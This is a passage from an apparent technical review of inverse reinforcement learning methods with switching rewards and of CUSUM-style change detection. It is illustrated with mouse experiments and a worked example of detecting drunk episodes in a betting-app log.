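Zhu and colleagues compared their method with dynamic IRL on the same data. Early on, dynamic IRL overestimated the probability of giving up, and after the eighth step it underestimated it. With its smoothness setting tuned, dynamic IRL recovered the policy for reaching the goal better than their method did, with an error in value of 2.97 against 5.58, but it did poorly on the policy for giving up. A method that described sober betting well and drunk betting badly would create the same problem for an analyst looking for manipulated episodes.

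They conclude that animals' goals change in steps rather than smoothly. The simulation cannot support this because its agent changed abruptly by design. Their method also predicted better than dynamic IRL when both had only one reward, so part of its advantage came from how it calculates rewards. The labyrinth data are better evidence, because allowing more modes considerably improved their method's predictions for the thirsty mice, while allowing more goal maps improved those of dynamic IRL only slightly.

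In another experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts over 64 sessions. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the researchers swapped the spouts once a mouse was mostly choosing correctly. Zhu and colleagues reported three modes. In "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not. In "disengaged", it stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure. In "exploration", it usually switched whether or not it had just received water.

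The mice chose the correct spout on 74% of trials overall, compared with 86% in the exploitation mode, 64% in the disengaged mode and 56% in the exploration mode. These differences follow largely from how mice behave in each mode, so they are weaker confirmation than they seem. A mouse that chooses at random after every failure will make more mistakes than one that switches, whatever the cause of its random choices.

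### Switches that depend on place and recent steps

SWIRL, a method by Ke and colleagues, adds two kinds of dependence on the past. The chance of switching modes depends on the current state as well as the current mode, as in the work of Nguyen and colleagues. The reward can also depend on the last few states, not only the current one.

The first addition could make drunk episodes easier to detect if the log recorded where the person was. Suppose someone is certainly sober at one offer. With the usual 0.01 chance of being drunk at the next, they must accept four offers in a row before drunkenness becomes more likely than not. If that chance were 0.10 in a pub, two acceptances would be enough. The analyst would find real episodes sooner, but would also be quicker to suspect a sober person who happened to accept two good bets in a pub.

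The second addition could separate drunk betting from chasing losses. Some people bet more after losing, even when sober. If the reward for accepting a bet can depend on whether the last one lost, the model can explain a run of bets after a loss without a change of mode. A model without this feature may wrongly attribute the same run to a "drunk" mode.

SWIRL's memory is short, however. Ke and colleagues used two states of history for most of their labyrinth results and tried up to four. Sheng and colleagues point out that a history of two turns 127 labyrinth positions into 16,129 combinations, and each further step multiplies that number by 127. SWIRL therefore cannot track the number of drinks over an evening unless the analyst includes a running total in the state.

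#### The simulation with known modes

Ke and colleagues tested SWIRL on 200 simulated trajectories of 500 steps each. The agent moved around a 5×5 grid and alternated between two goals, reaching water and returning home. Water was available only once per visit, so the water reward depended on the agent's previous position. The agent was more likely to switch goals after reaching the current one.

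The researchers fitted models to 80% of the trajectories and measured how well they recovered the true modes in the other 20%. They compared four versions of SWIRL, with and without each of the two additions. Only the versions with state-dependent switching recovered the modes accurately and reliably, and only the full version also recovered the rewards accurately. The data came from an agent that behaved exactly as the full version assumes, so the result shows that the algorithm can recover the modes and rewards when its assumptions hold.

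They also randomly shuffled some of the states and actions in the training data. The full version remained accurate with less than 10% shuffled, gave reasonable results up to 30%, and deteriorated beyond that. This suggests that scattered errors in a betting log would do limited damage.

Missing data about drinking are unlikely to be scattered, though. A drunk person might switch to betting in cash or lose their phone, and the gaps would then fall inside the episodes the analyst wants to find, a case that random shuffling does not test.

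#### Mice in the labyrinth

Ke and colleagues divided the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, whereas the earlier analyses used trajectories of about 20 steps. They did not have to select similar routes first. Analysing these longer, unselected trajectories is closer to searching a person's full record, which is mostly ordinary behaviour with no common starting point.

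The full version predicted held-out behaviour better than the three simpler ones and found modes for water, home and exploration. Its segments were also cleaner, with visits to the water port near the end of water segments and visits to the entrance usually at the end of home segments. The simpler versions switched more often and labelled some stretches "water" even though the mouse never went to the port during them.

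This agreement is more impressive because Ke and colleagues did not tell the algorithm where the water was. But it is still agreement between two parts of the same record, since the port is one of the 127 positions and the data included each visit to it. It is like confirming a "betting mode" by showing that it contained many bets.

#### Comparing rewards with dopamine

Ke and colleagues' other experiment used data from mice wandering around an empty arena. Researchers filmed the mice and recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in part of the brain. Ke and colleagues analysed 159 trajectories, each a sequence of 300 short behaviours such as sniffing, grooming and running. They fitted five modes without using the dopamine data, then compared each mode's inferred rewards with the average dopamine changes during that mode.

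| Mode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with dopamine | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Dopamine and inferred reward shared at most about 23% of their variation (a correlation of 0.48), and in mode 2 they were almost unrelated. The comparison gives modest support to some of the inferred rewards, but it does not test whether the algorithm correctly identified when the mode changed. Testing this for drinking would require comparing the mode probabilities with the person's blood alcohol over time.

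Adding history to the reward made predictions worse in this experiment, although it had improved them in the labyrinth. Ke and colleagues suggest this happened because they had merged repeated behaviours into one step, so steps no longer covered a fixed length of time. The betting log has the same problem, since two successive offers may be a minute or a week apart.

### Switches that depend on the whole evening

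PRISM, a method from Sheng and colleagues, removes the fixed window. It uses a recurrent neural network, which reads the record one step at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step, the network gives each mode a weight. PRISM multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed action under that mode's policy, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the mode probabilities.

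This could represent causes that accumulate. Someone might get drunk after the fourth drink, or give in the fifth time a friend asks them to bet. A fixed transition table cannot represent either case, and SWIRL can only if the relevant events fall within the short history it uses.

Sheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that became frustrated. The agent headed for one corner of a 5×5 grid and could give up and return to the start. A hidden counter went up by one each time the agent met a barrier. The chance of switching was 15% at a count of one, 30% at two and so on up to 90%, and the counter returned to zero after a switch.

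Several methods were fitted to 1,024 trajectories. The table shows how far the values implied by the recovered rewards were from the correct values under each of the agent's two goals, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Reaching the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two modes | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two modes | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Same reward calculation, one mode | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

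PRISM did best on the reward for giving up, but only slightly better than the method without memory. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error under both goals, but in their own figures the single-reward model did better on reaching the goal. PRISM also had the best held-out log-likelihood, with the method without memory again close behind. In the plotted example, PRISM's mode probabilities followed the hidden counter and changed sharply after repeated barriers.

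Although the counter was hidden, the network could learn from the agent's visible positions when the agent had met a barrier. A betting log does not record drinks, so PRISM could count them only if the analyst added data such as bar payments. Social pressure that arrives as messages in the betting app would be easier to detect because the log could include the messages.

### Did PRISM see the action it was predicting?

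In the labyrinth, PRISM with three modes had a log-likelihood of −0.65 per step on held-out data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means that PRISM gave the observed action a probability of about 52% at a typical step, and SWIRL about 48%. Choosing at random among the four possible actions would give 25%.

The comparison between SWIRL and PRISM may not be fair. Ke and colleagues calculate SWIRL's score with the forward pass, which never uses an action to predict itself. PRISM's network receives the current action as input, so its score may depend on the action being predicted.

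In the betting example, suppose the network assigns every acceptance to the drunk mode and every refusal to the sober mode. The score would then use a probability of 0.70 for each acceptance and 0.80 for each refusal. These add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so they are not a valid prediction of what the person will do.

| Method of scoring the betting log | Average score per offer |
|---|---|
| One reward for the whole log | −0.56 |
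| Two modes, with the true mode known at every offer | −0.51 |
| Two modes, with the mode chosen after seeing the action | −0.26 |

The last method would appear to predict far better than an analyst who knew exactly when the person was drunk. It would also label every isolated acceptance as a drunk episode lasting one offer.

Training pushes the network in this direction because in each round the network learns to match mode probabilities that already include how well each mode explains the observed action. If an acceptance starts with even odds of being drunk or sober, the target becomes 3.5 to 1 after one round. If the network matched each target exactly, the odds would reach about 12 to 1 after the second round and 43 to 1 after the third. For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues added penalties for changing mode too often, which would limit this effect, but they set the penalties to zero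 in their other experiments.

The close match between training and test scores in the labyrinth, −0.64 and −0.65, does not rule out the problem, because the network receives the current action in both cases. But there is some evidence that the problem does not fully explain the scores. A transformer version of PRISM also received the actions but scored only −0.87 with three modes, no better than a single reward. Sheng and colleagues also tried a version in which the starting estimate for each mode depended only on earlier information. They say it achieved a comparable log-likelihood, although its rewards were harder to interpret.

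The comparison also used SWIRL with a history of two states, although Ke and colleagues had obtained better scores with three and four. PRISM's lead of 0.08 is therefore weak evidence that remembering more of the past helps. Someone could test this by refitting PRISM without the current action in the network's input and comparing it with the best version of SWIRL.

This objection applies less to the frustration experiment, where error is measured by comparing the inferred rewards with the true ones. A flaw in the prediction score cannot directly improve those error figures, although the same flaw in training could still affect the inferred rewards.

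### Why a good score and a clear name do not establish a cause

The analyst labels the modes after fitting them, so even a fair held-out score cannot show whether a mode reflects drinking or a weekend promotion. Telling these apart would require data on when the person drank or when the promotion ran.

A model with several rewards can also predict behaviour better than a single-reward model while finding the wrong episodes. In the simulation by Ke and colleagues, all four versions of SWIRL predicted held-out data better than the single-reward model, but two identified the modes poorly. An extra mode can improve predictions by compensating for errors elsewhere in the model, such as a reward that should depend on the previous step but doesn't.

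The names are less secure still. Four groups analysed mice from the same labyrinth experiment and described their results as follows.

| Analysis | Steps per trajectory | Thirsty mice | Mice with enough water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | About 20 | Water, home | Explore, home |
| Zhu and colleagues | About 20 | Thirsty, tired | Exploring, tired |
| Ke and colleagues | 500 | Water, home, explore | – |
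| Sheng and colleagues | 500 | Water, home, explore | – |

In all the analyses, the mice sometimes headed for the entrance. The label "tired" gives a reason for going there, whereas "home" only describes where a mouse was going. The mouse might have been tired, had enough to drink or felt safer near its nest, and it would have taken the same route in each case. Similarly, the label "drunk" gives a reason for behaviour that "accepts more bets" only describes.

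The researchers also used interpretability to choose among models. Zhu and colleagues considered both two and three modes reasonable for the spout experiment, and chose three partly because the result made biological sense. Sheng and colleagues did much the same with the robot arms. This is a sensible way to get a readable description, but if an analyst discards models whose modes have no obvious name, being able to name the modes in the chosen model is not independent evidence that the model is right.

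Modes also turn up in ordinary behaviour, without intoxication or social pressure. Sheng and colleagues named the four robot-arm modes approach, grasp, carry and idle, which correspond to parts of the task. The "disengaged" mice in the spout experiment chose erratically after a failure, and an analyst who saw the same pattern in people at a pub might easily mistake it for intoxication.

The thirsty mice offer a better basis for naming a cause because the experimenters controlled their access to water. Zhu and colleagues found a "thirsty" mode in these mice but not in the others. However, the labyrinth also differed between the two groups. Only the thirsty mice had a water port, so the others could not have shown a preference for visiting one.

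The researchers also fitted the two groups separately, so they didn't test whether the algorithm could identify which trajectories came from thirsty mice. A test closer to the betting problem would mix the trajectories from both groups, hide the labels and check whether the modes matched the labels. Both groups would need access to a water port in the same labyrinth, because otherwise the algorithm could separate them by where they found water.

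### Tests on people

None of these experiments was designed to detect the effects of alcohol, drugs or social pressure. Their subjects were taxi drivers, robot operators and a driver in a simulator. The results suggest that switching-reward methods can describe human behaviour within a single task, but they don't show how often a method would detect a drunk episode or wrongly flag a sober one.

A direct test would need a separate record of when each person was drunk or under pressure. Researchers would fit the modes to the choices alone, then compare them with the record step by step. Ke and colleagues could measure accuracy this way for their simulated agent because they had programmed its changes of mode. For a person, the comparison would also have to include sober evenings with unusual betting, such as after a pay rise or during a major tournament, because a method is most likely to mistake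 those for drunk ones.

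## How much behaviour is needed to detect an episode?

One accepted bet is weak evidence of drinking, because the person in the betting example also accepts a fifth of offers when sober. An analyst has to add up evidence from many choices until chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The number of choices needed depends mostly on how differently the person behaves in the two modes.

### Adding up the evidence

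The evidence from one choice is its log-likelihood ratio, which is the log of the ratio of its probability in the drunk mode to its probability in the sober mode. An acceptance scores ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25 and a refusal scores ln(0.30/0.80) = −0.98. In a richer record, both probabilities come from the modes' Boltzmann policies and vary with the situation. Refusing an offer so bad that the person would decline it drunk or sober scores almost zero, so a hundred such refusals would provide almost no evidence.

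A plain running total of these scores would not work. The average score of a sober choice is −0.53, so after 1,000 sober offers the total would be about −530, and no evening of drinking could bring it back above zero. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t),

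where ℓ_t is the score of choice t. The rule raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The table shows a person who declines one offer while sober and then accepts eight of the next ten. The threshold is ln 1,000 = 6.9.

| Offer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
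| W | 0 | 1.25 | 2.51 | 3.76 | 2.78 | 4.03 | 5.28 | 4.30 | 5.55 | 6.81 | 8.06 |

The alarm comes at the eleventh offer. A lower threshold would have triggered it sooner but would also cause more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average rises at observation 500 by an amount too small to see in a plot. CUSUM detected the rise 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 when the threshold was 1.

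### The expected delay

The average score of a drunk choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of drunk from sober behaviour. For two distributions P and R over the same actions, the definition is

D(P‖R) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/R(a)).

In the betting example, the divergence is 0.70 × 1.25 − 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.58 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if the person behaves identically in both modes, and it grows as the two policies become more different.

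The usual approximation for the delay follows directly. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains it, each observation after the change supplies D nats on average, and a limit on false alarms requires the detector to collect a certain number of nats before it stops:

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / D.

If the analyst will tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 sober offers, the detection delay is 6.9/0.58, or about 12 offers, which is slightly longer than the average drunk episode of 11 offers.

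If drinking raises the person's acceptance rate only from 20% to 35%, the divergence falls to 0.061 nats and the delay rises to about 113 offers, ten times the length of an average episode. The rise in the acceptance rate is 30% as large as before, but each offer provides only about 10% as much evidence, because for small changes in the rate, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.

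| Acceptance rate when drunk | Evidence per offer | Delay | Extra delay if false alarms must be ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.58 nats | 12 offers | 4 offers |
| 35% | 0.061 nats | 113 offers | 38 offers |

No other rule can do much better than CUSUM with the same data. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that, as the limit on false alarms becomes very strict, the formula gives the shortest delay any rule can achieve within that limit, and CUSUM achieves it. With ordinary limits the formula is only approximate. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives bounds that hold at any threshold. For the betting example with h = 6.9, the expected delay is at most about 15 offers and the mean time between false alarms is at least 1,000 offers. The second bound is conservative here, since a direct calculation gives a mean above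 5,000.

Knowing how often episodes start barely helps either. Xie and colleagues describe a Bayesian version of the problem in which the change has a fixed chance of happening at each step. A chance of 0.01 per offer adds only 0.01 nats to the 0.58 nats from the choices.

More informative choices help far more. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* looks for the point at which an AI language model's answer starts to contain invented facts. It uses 33 measurements at each token (a word or part of a word) and estimates that together they supply about 3.5 nats. At that rate, the delay would be two steps if one false alarm per 1,000 steps were allowed. A log that contains only "accept" or "decline" supplies much less information. If the app also stored the size of each stake, and stakes supplied another 0.58 nats independently of acceptance, the delay would halve to six offers. Sensor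 data could shorten it in the same way.

### Episodes that end before the alarm

Working through the possible sequences of choices shows that CUSUM raises an alarm during about 40% of drunk episodes in the example. Episodes average 11 offers, close to CUSUM's delay of 12, but their lengths vary so much that only 35% last for 12 offers or more and 38% end within five. Starting from zero, W needs at least six acceptances to reach the threshold of 6.9, so CUSUM cannot detect those short episodes. Lowering the threshold to 5.3 raises the share detected to nearly half, with a false alarm about every 1,200 sober offers.

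Average delay is therefore the wrong measure for manipulated episodes. It comes from a theory about permanent changes, such as a machine that breaks and stays broken, where a late alarm is still useful. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) and *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) both argue that when changes end by themselves, the analyst should often maximise the probability of detection within a set time instead. Sokolov and colleagues make an exception for changes that are worth detecting even after they end, such as air pollution and the movement of drugs through the body. In the betting app example, a company that wants to offer a drunk customer a pause has to act during the episode, but a researcher studying last year's log can detect the episode after it has ended.

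Sokolov and colleagues also object to measuring false alarms by their average spacing. A rule that never raises an alarm in the first 1,000 offers but raises false alarms constantly afterwards would still have a good average. They prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm in any short stretch, given that none has occurred so far. Limiting that chance to 10% in any 100 offers guarantees an average of at least 901 offers before a false alarm, but an average that long does not guarantee the 10% limit.

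Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, study repeated episodes that each end in a return to normal, and count an alarm as a success only if it comes within a fixed window after an episode starts. They prove that if the window stays longer than the delay in the formula above by some fixed proportion, success becomes almost certain as the limit on false alarms tightens. In their simulations, the probability of success stayed at an intermediate level when the window matched that delay and fell when the window was shorter. By this standard, the average drunk episode is slightly too short for reliable detection, and at an acceptance rate of 35% it is far too short.

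Very short windows need a different rule. Tajer and Heydari's rule adds up the evidence for every possible start recent enough to count. They compared it with CUSUM and the Shewhart rule, which uses only the latest observation. In one test, each observation after the change supplied 0.5 nats, close to the betting figure, and the alarm had to come within two observations. With about 100 observations between false alarms, the new rule succeeded 19% of the time for the least favourable start, against 18% for Shewhart and 10% for CUSUM. When false alarms came every 20 observations, all three succeeded 43% to 46% of the time. So even the best rule would miss most drunk episodes if the app had to respond within two bets and could not interrupt sober customers often.

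### When the rewards are not known in advance

All these figures assume that the analyst knows how the person bets in both modes. Suppose the analyst builds the detector for a 70% acceptance rate, but drink raises this person's rate only to 35%. The average drunk choice then scores 0.35 × 1.25 − 0.65 × 0.98 = −0.20. W drifts down during the episode, and the alarm almost never sounds, however long the episode lasts. A detector built for 70% works reliably only if the true rate is above about 44%.

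Xie and colleagues describe two remedies for an unknown rate after the change. One is to try every possible rate and use whichever fits the recent choices best, and the other is to average over the possible rates. Either can respond to a rise to 35% or 70%. But more sober runs then resemble an episode at some rate, so the analyst has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. The analyst also loses the simple update of W, because computing these scores generally requires going back over the recent record at every step.

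Another solution is to learn the rewards from the person's own log first. If someone labelled 100 offers the person received while drunk, about nine episodes' worth, the analyst could estimate the drunk value of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.22. This is precise enough to show that the person prefers to accept when drunk. Without labels the estimate would be less certain, because the analyst would also have to infer when the person was drunk. The transition table is harder to learn. Nine episodes contain only nine moves from drunk to sober, so the estimated probability of that move, 0.09, has a standard error of about 0.03, or a third of its value. Reducing the error to a tenth of the estimate takes around 100 episodes, or a log of about 11,000 offers in this example.

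The simple scores also treat choices within a mode as independent, so CUSUM could flag a run of loss-chasing as drinking when the person is sober. Xie and colleagues explain that conditioning each probability on the earlier record corrects this, but the correction works only if the analyst has modelled the loss-chasing habit correctly.

### Looking back over the whole record

A researcher who reads the log months later can also run the backward pass, and can fit the rewards to the entire log before judging any one evening.

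Hindsight helps to detect a typical episode but still leaves doubt. For example, a person might accept eight of 11 offers, with the three refusals scattered among them and ordinary refusals on either side of the run. The choices in the run are about 1,200 times as probable if the person was drunk throughout it as if they were sober. But drunk episodes are uncommon, and this one would have to start and end at particular offers. After allowing for this and for slightly earlier or later starts and ends, the odds that the run contains a drunk episode are only about four to one. If drink raises acceptance only to 35%, a typical episode of 11 offers contains four acceptances, and 16% of sober stretches of that length contain at least as many, so a single episode of that kind can't be detected reliably even in hindsight.

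Pooling several episodes can show that drinking affects behaviour even when no single episode is clear. If the analyst suspects Friday nights, each one provides about 0.67 nats of evidence at the 35% rate, so ten provide 6.7, roughly what the live detector needed for one alarm. The analyst must choose Fridays for a reason other than the betting, such as a regular pub night, because trying all seven nights and keeping the most unusual one would make a chance pattern look like evidence.

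Pooling data from many evenings can show that a person tends to accept more bets on Fridays, but not whether they were drunk on the second Friday in March. Switching-reward IRL also pools data when it fits one reward to all the stretches it assigns to a mode. A longer log therefore improves its estimates of the rewards, but the evidence for when behaviour changed on a particular evening still comes from the choices around that evening.

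### Why rare episodes produce many false flags

Suppose a method flags 80% of drunk offers and wrongly flags 10% of sober ones. Because 90% of the offers are sober, the method would on average flag 8 drunk offers and 9 sober ones in every 100, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

| In 1,000 offers | Drunk | Sober | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |

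Only 80 of the 170 flagged offers, or 47%, are drunk offers. A crude rule that flagged every acceptance would be right 28% of the time. To raise the share of flags that are correct to 90% without missing more drunk offers, the method would have to cut its false flags from 10% of sober offers to 1%.

If the same method is used on someone who is drunk for only 1% of offers, the person is drunk for about 7% of the offers it flags. The method still distinguishes drunk choices from sober ones as well as before, but the percentage is low because the person is rarely drunk. Fitting the rewards more accurately cannot correct this.

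A false-flag rate of 10% per offer is much looser than one false alarm per 1,000 offers, and reported accuracy may be based on either. With the CUSUM threshold at 5.3, 10,000 offers from the person in the example would produce roughly 43 true alarms and 7 or 8 false ones, so about 85% of alarms would be correct. If the person had got drunk only once in those 10,000 offers, the rule would have about an even chance of detecting it and would still raise about eight false alarms. An alarm is therefore most likely to be wrong for someone who rarely drinks.

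### Finding the fewest changes that fit

The methods so far assume a small number of recurring modes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) presents an algorithm that makes no assumption about how many rewards there are, how long each lasts or whether any recurs. It takes the person's policy at every time step and finds a sequence of rewards that explains those policies with the fewest changes. Some preference of this kind is necessary, because a reward that changes at every step can reproduce any changing policy.

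The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It looks for the longest final stretch that one fixed reward can explain, and it can test each candidate stretch by solving a set of linear equations. It marks a switch where that stretch begins, then finds the longest stretch that ends there, and continues until it reaches the first step. To save time, it finds each boundary by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions.

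Shehab and colleagues prove that no other solution has fewer switches. Each stretch already extends as far back as it can, so any other valid solution must place its last switch at the same step or later. The same holds for each earlier switch, so any other solution needs at least as many stretches to cover the record.

Unlike the usual hidden-mode methods, the algorithm assumes that people foresee how their rewards will change, so the value of an action today depends on tomorrow's reward, even if it differs from today's. It would still fail to predict that someone blocks the betting app before a night out, because it judges the choices they make while drunk by the values they hold while drunk.

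#### The test with five switches

Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent in a 5×5 grid over 50 time steps. The reward changed at five randomly chosen steps, and they repeated the experiment with ten sets of rewards. When they supplied the agent's exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches every time. They then had it estimate the policy from recorded trajectories. The table shows the average number of switches found and a score for how well the inferred stretches matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

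| Number of trajectories | Switches found | Match with true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With 200,000 trajectories, the algorithm missed about four of the five switches, but it never found more switches than there were. This is because it accepts a fixed reward for a stretch if that reward fits any policy within the margin of error. Less data widens that margin, so one reward can cover a longer stretch. An analyst using this method would miss many episodes but could be more confident in the ones it found.

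#### Why it needs so many trajectories

The algorithm estimates a separate policy for each time step. With 25 squares and 50 steps, it has to estimate 1,250 sets of action probabilities, each using only the trajectories that were in that square at that step. If visits were spread evenly, 200,000 trajectories would give 8,000 visits for each set. At the 99.99% confidence level that Shehab and colleagues chose, the log-probability of an action taken one time in five would then have a margin of error of about 0.14. The changes they were trying to detect were of similar size, since at each switch they added a random amount to every reward, up to 0.1 at first and up to 0.4 later. With 8,000,000 trajectories, the margin would shrink to 0.02.

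Drink has a much larger effect in the betting example, so the algorithm would need less data there. Its margins of error for the 20% and 70% acceptance rates stop overlapping at about 400 observations of each offer, all at the same time step. The person would therefore have to go through the same sequence of offers about 400 times, getting drunk at the same point each time, and a real log contains that sequence only once. From one trajectory, the algorithm estimates that the person either always or never accepts each offer, with a margin of error that covers every possible acceptance rate.

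Practical methods therefore need stronger assumptions to learn from less data. A model with two recurring modes can combine the offers from every drunk evening, and its transition table lets it use neighbouring choices to help infer the mode behind each choice. Ke and colleagues recovered two goals in a similar grid from 160 training trajectories of 500 steps, or 80,000 steps, while the largest dataset of Shehab and colleagues had 400 million steps. The comparison is rough because the goals of Ke and colleagues were easier to distinguish, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

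Each assumption can also be wrong for a particular person. If someone bets boldly when drunk with friends and cautiously when drunk alone, a two-mode model may fit one blended reward to both kinds of evening, or assign the cautious evenings to the sober mode. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm would allow a separate reward for each evening, but it cannot carry information from one evening to the next.

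Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming that every reward is a mixture of a few basic features. They simulated an agent whose interest in home and water drifted over time, and recovered both features more cleanly than dynamic IRL did. They gave dynamic IRL far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many, so the comparison favours their method. They then learned rewards from the exact policy in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in two altered grids. In the grid with added barriers, their method's average log-likelihood was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.355 for dynamic IRL. The features let the method share information between time steps, which the minimum-switch algorithm cannot do.

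### Tracking a reward while data arrive

To follow a person's values live, an app would have to update its estimate after every choice and use some rule for how quickly to discount old ones. The simplest tracker is a running average that gives the newest choice a fixed weight and shrinks the weight of all earlier ones. Xie and colleagues include it among the standard methods of detecting change, and it needs no model of drunk behaviour. The table shows how an average that starts at the sober rate of 20% would respond to 11 offers while the person is drunk. The last column is the expected rise divided by the standard deviation of the average during sober betting.

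| Weight on the newest choice | Average rate after 11 drunk offers | Standard deviation when sober | Rise relative to sober variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30% | 4 points | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 54% | 9 points | 3.7 |
| 0.30 | 69% | 17 points | 2.9 |

Choosing the weight involves the same trade-off as choosing the smoothness setting in dynamic IRL. Of these three weights, 0.10 works best because it gives the average a memory of about ten offers, close to the length of an episode. The best weight for a ten-minute burst of pressure from a friend would be larger, so no single weight suits both kinds of episode.

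Research on tracking a full reward function in this way uses a rather different kind of data. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) mathematically analyses a reward that jumps between values at random but rarely. Krishnamurthy (2025) develops the method further in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, motivated mainly by radar systems that adapt to their targets. The observer sees noisy gradients from agents that are still learning. Each gradient measures how an agent could change its settings to gain more reward. The observer's algorithm gives most weight to gradients measured near its own current position, takes a small step in the direction they indicate and adds random noise. Its positions gradually gather where the reward is high, and their distribution shows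 the shape of the reward function.

This would be hard to apply to the betting log. Accepting a bet shows which of two options a person chose, not the direction in which a small change of habits would make them better off. The amount of data is also very different. In one of Krishnamurthy's examples, 100,000 simulated agents took 100 learning steps each, which gave 10 million observations of a fixed reward with two parameters. The tracking analysis also assumes that jumps are infrequent compared with the algorithm's updates, whereas a drunk episode lasts only about 11 choices.

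If the app had already learned the sober and drunk rewards from an older log, it could run the forward pass after each offer without having to track an unknown reward. That would take very little data on the night, but it would work only for the kinds of episode in the older log. The first time the person took cocaine, or a friend talked them into betting, the app would have to classify the new behaviour as either sober or drunk.

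## Do alcohol and other drugs change what a person values, or something else?

In the betting example, alcohol makes accepting a bet more rewarding and changes nothing else. A real drug might instead make the person choose carelessly, learn too much from a lucky win or ignore later consequences, and each of these could also lead them to accept more bets. Switching-reward methods normally let only the reward differ between modes, so they would model any of these changes as a change in reward.

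### What a drug could alter

| Part of the model | What it controls | How drink could increase betting through it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | How much the person values each outcome | Betting becomes more exciting |
| Choice consistency | How reliably they pick the option they value more | They accept bets they would rather decline |
| Learning rate | How far each outcome shifts their expectations | Two quick wins convince them that the app pays well |
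| Discount factor | How much later rewards count | Tomorrow's empty account matters less |
| Attention | Which features of an offer enter the decision | They notice the jackpot but not the odds |
| Beliefs | What they expect each action to lead to | They overestimate their chance of winning |

A drug could also impair planning. Someone who cannot think three steps ahead behaves much like someone with a low discount factor, even if they care about the future as much as ever.

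These changes have different consequences. Asking the person to confirm each bet would prevent many bets they accepted carelessly but few that they wanted to make. If the drug affected only how much they learned from wins, they would bet more after winning but not at the start of the evening.

### How careless choices can look like a new reward

Suppose alcohol halves a person's choice consistency from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the value of accepting a bet at −1.39. The log-odds of accepting become 0.5 × −1.39 = −0.69, and the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 33%. An analyst who assumes that consistency is still 1 would wrongly infer that the value of accepting had risen to −0.69. More offers of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because both explanations predict a 33% acceptance rate.

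Lower consistency can only move the acceptance rate towards 50%. It could explain a rise from 20% to 33%, or even to 45%, but not the rise to 70% in the original example.

Bets that the person likes when sober offer a simple way to check whether drink changes what they value or makes their choices less consistent. If they normally accept 80% of these bets, halving their consistency would lower that rate to 67%. If drink instead raised the value of every bet by 0.69, the rate would rise to 89%. On average, about 17 such bets offered while the person was drunk would be enough to favour the correct explanation by 20 to 1.

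A choice among three or more options provides another check. Suppose the app lets the person decline, place a small bet or place a large one. The table compares halving consistency with raising the value of both bets by 0.99. Both changes produce the same overall amount of betting.

| | Decline | Small bet | Large bet | Small bets per large bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 80% | 16% | 4% | 4 |
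| Consistency halved | 60% | 27% | 13% | 2 |
| Both bets worth 0.99 more | 60% | 32% | 8% | 4 |

Lower consistency makes the choice probabilities of all the options more equal, so the large bet becomes more likely relative to the small one, whereas an equal rise in the value of both bets leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The difference is hard to detect in practice because each offer made while the person is drunk provides only about 0.02 nats of evidence for distinguishing the last two rows. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 150 such offers, or 14 average episodes.

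The test can show that a fall in consistency is not the only change, but it can never rule out a change in reward. If drink raised the value of the small bet by 0.80 and the large bet by 1.50, the choices would match the "consistency halved" row exactly. Such a coincidence is less plausible with more options. A fall in consistency multiplies the log-odds between every pair of options by the same factor, so with ten options a change in reward would have to shift nine values in exactly the right proportions to produce the same choices.

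### Which modelling errors matter most

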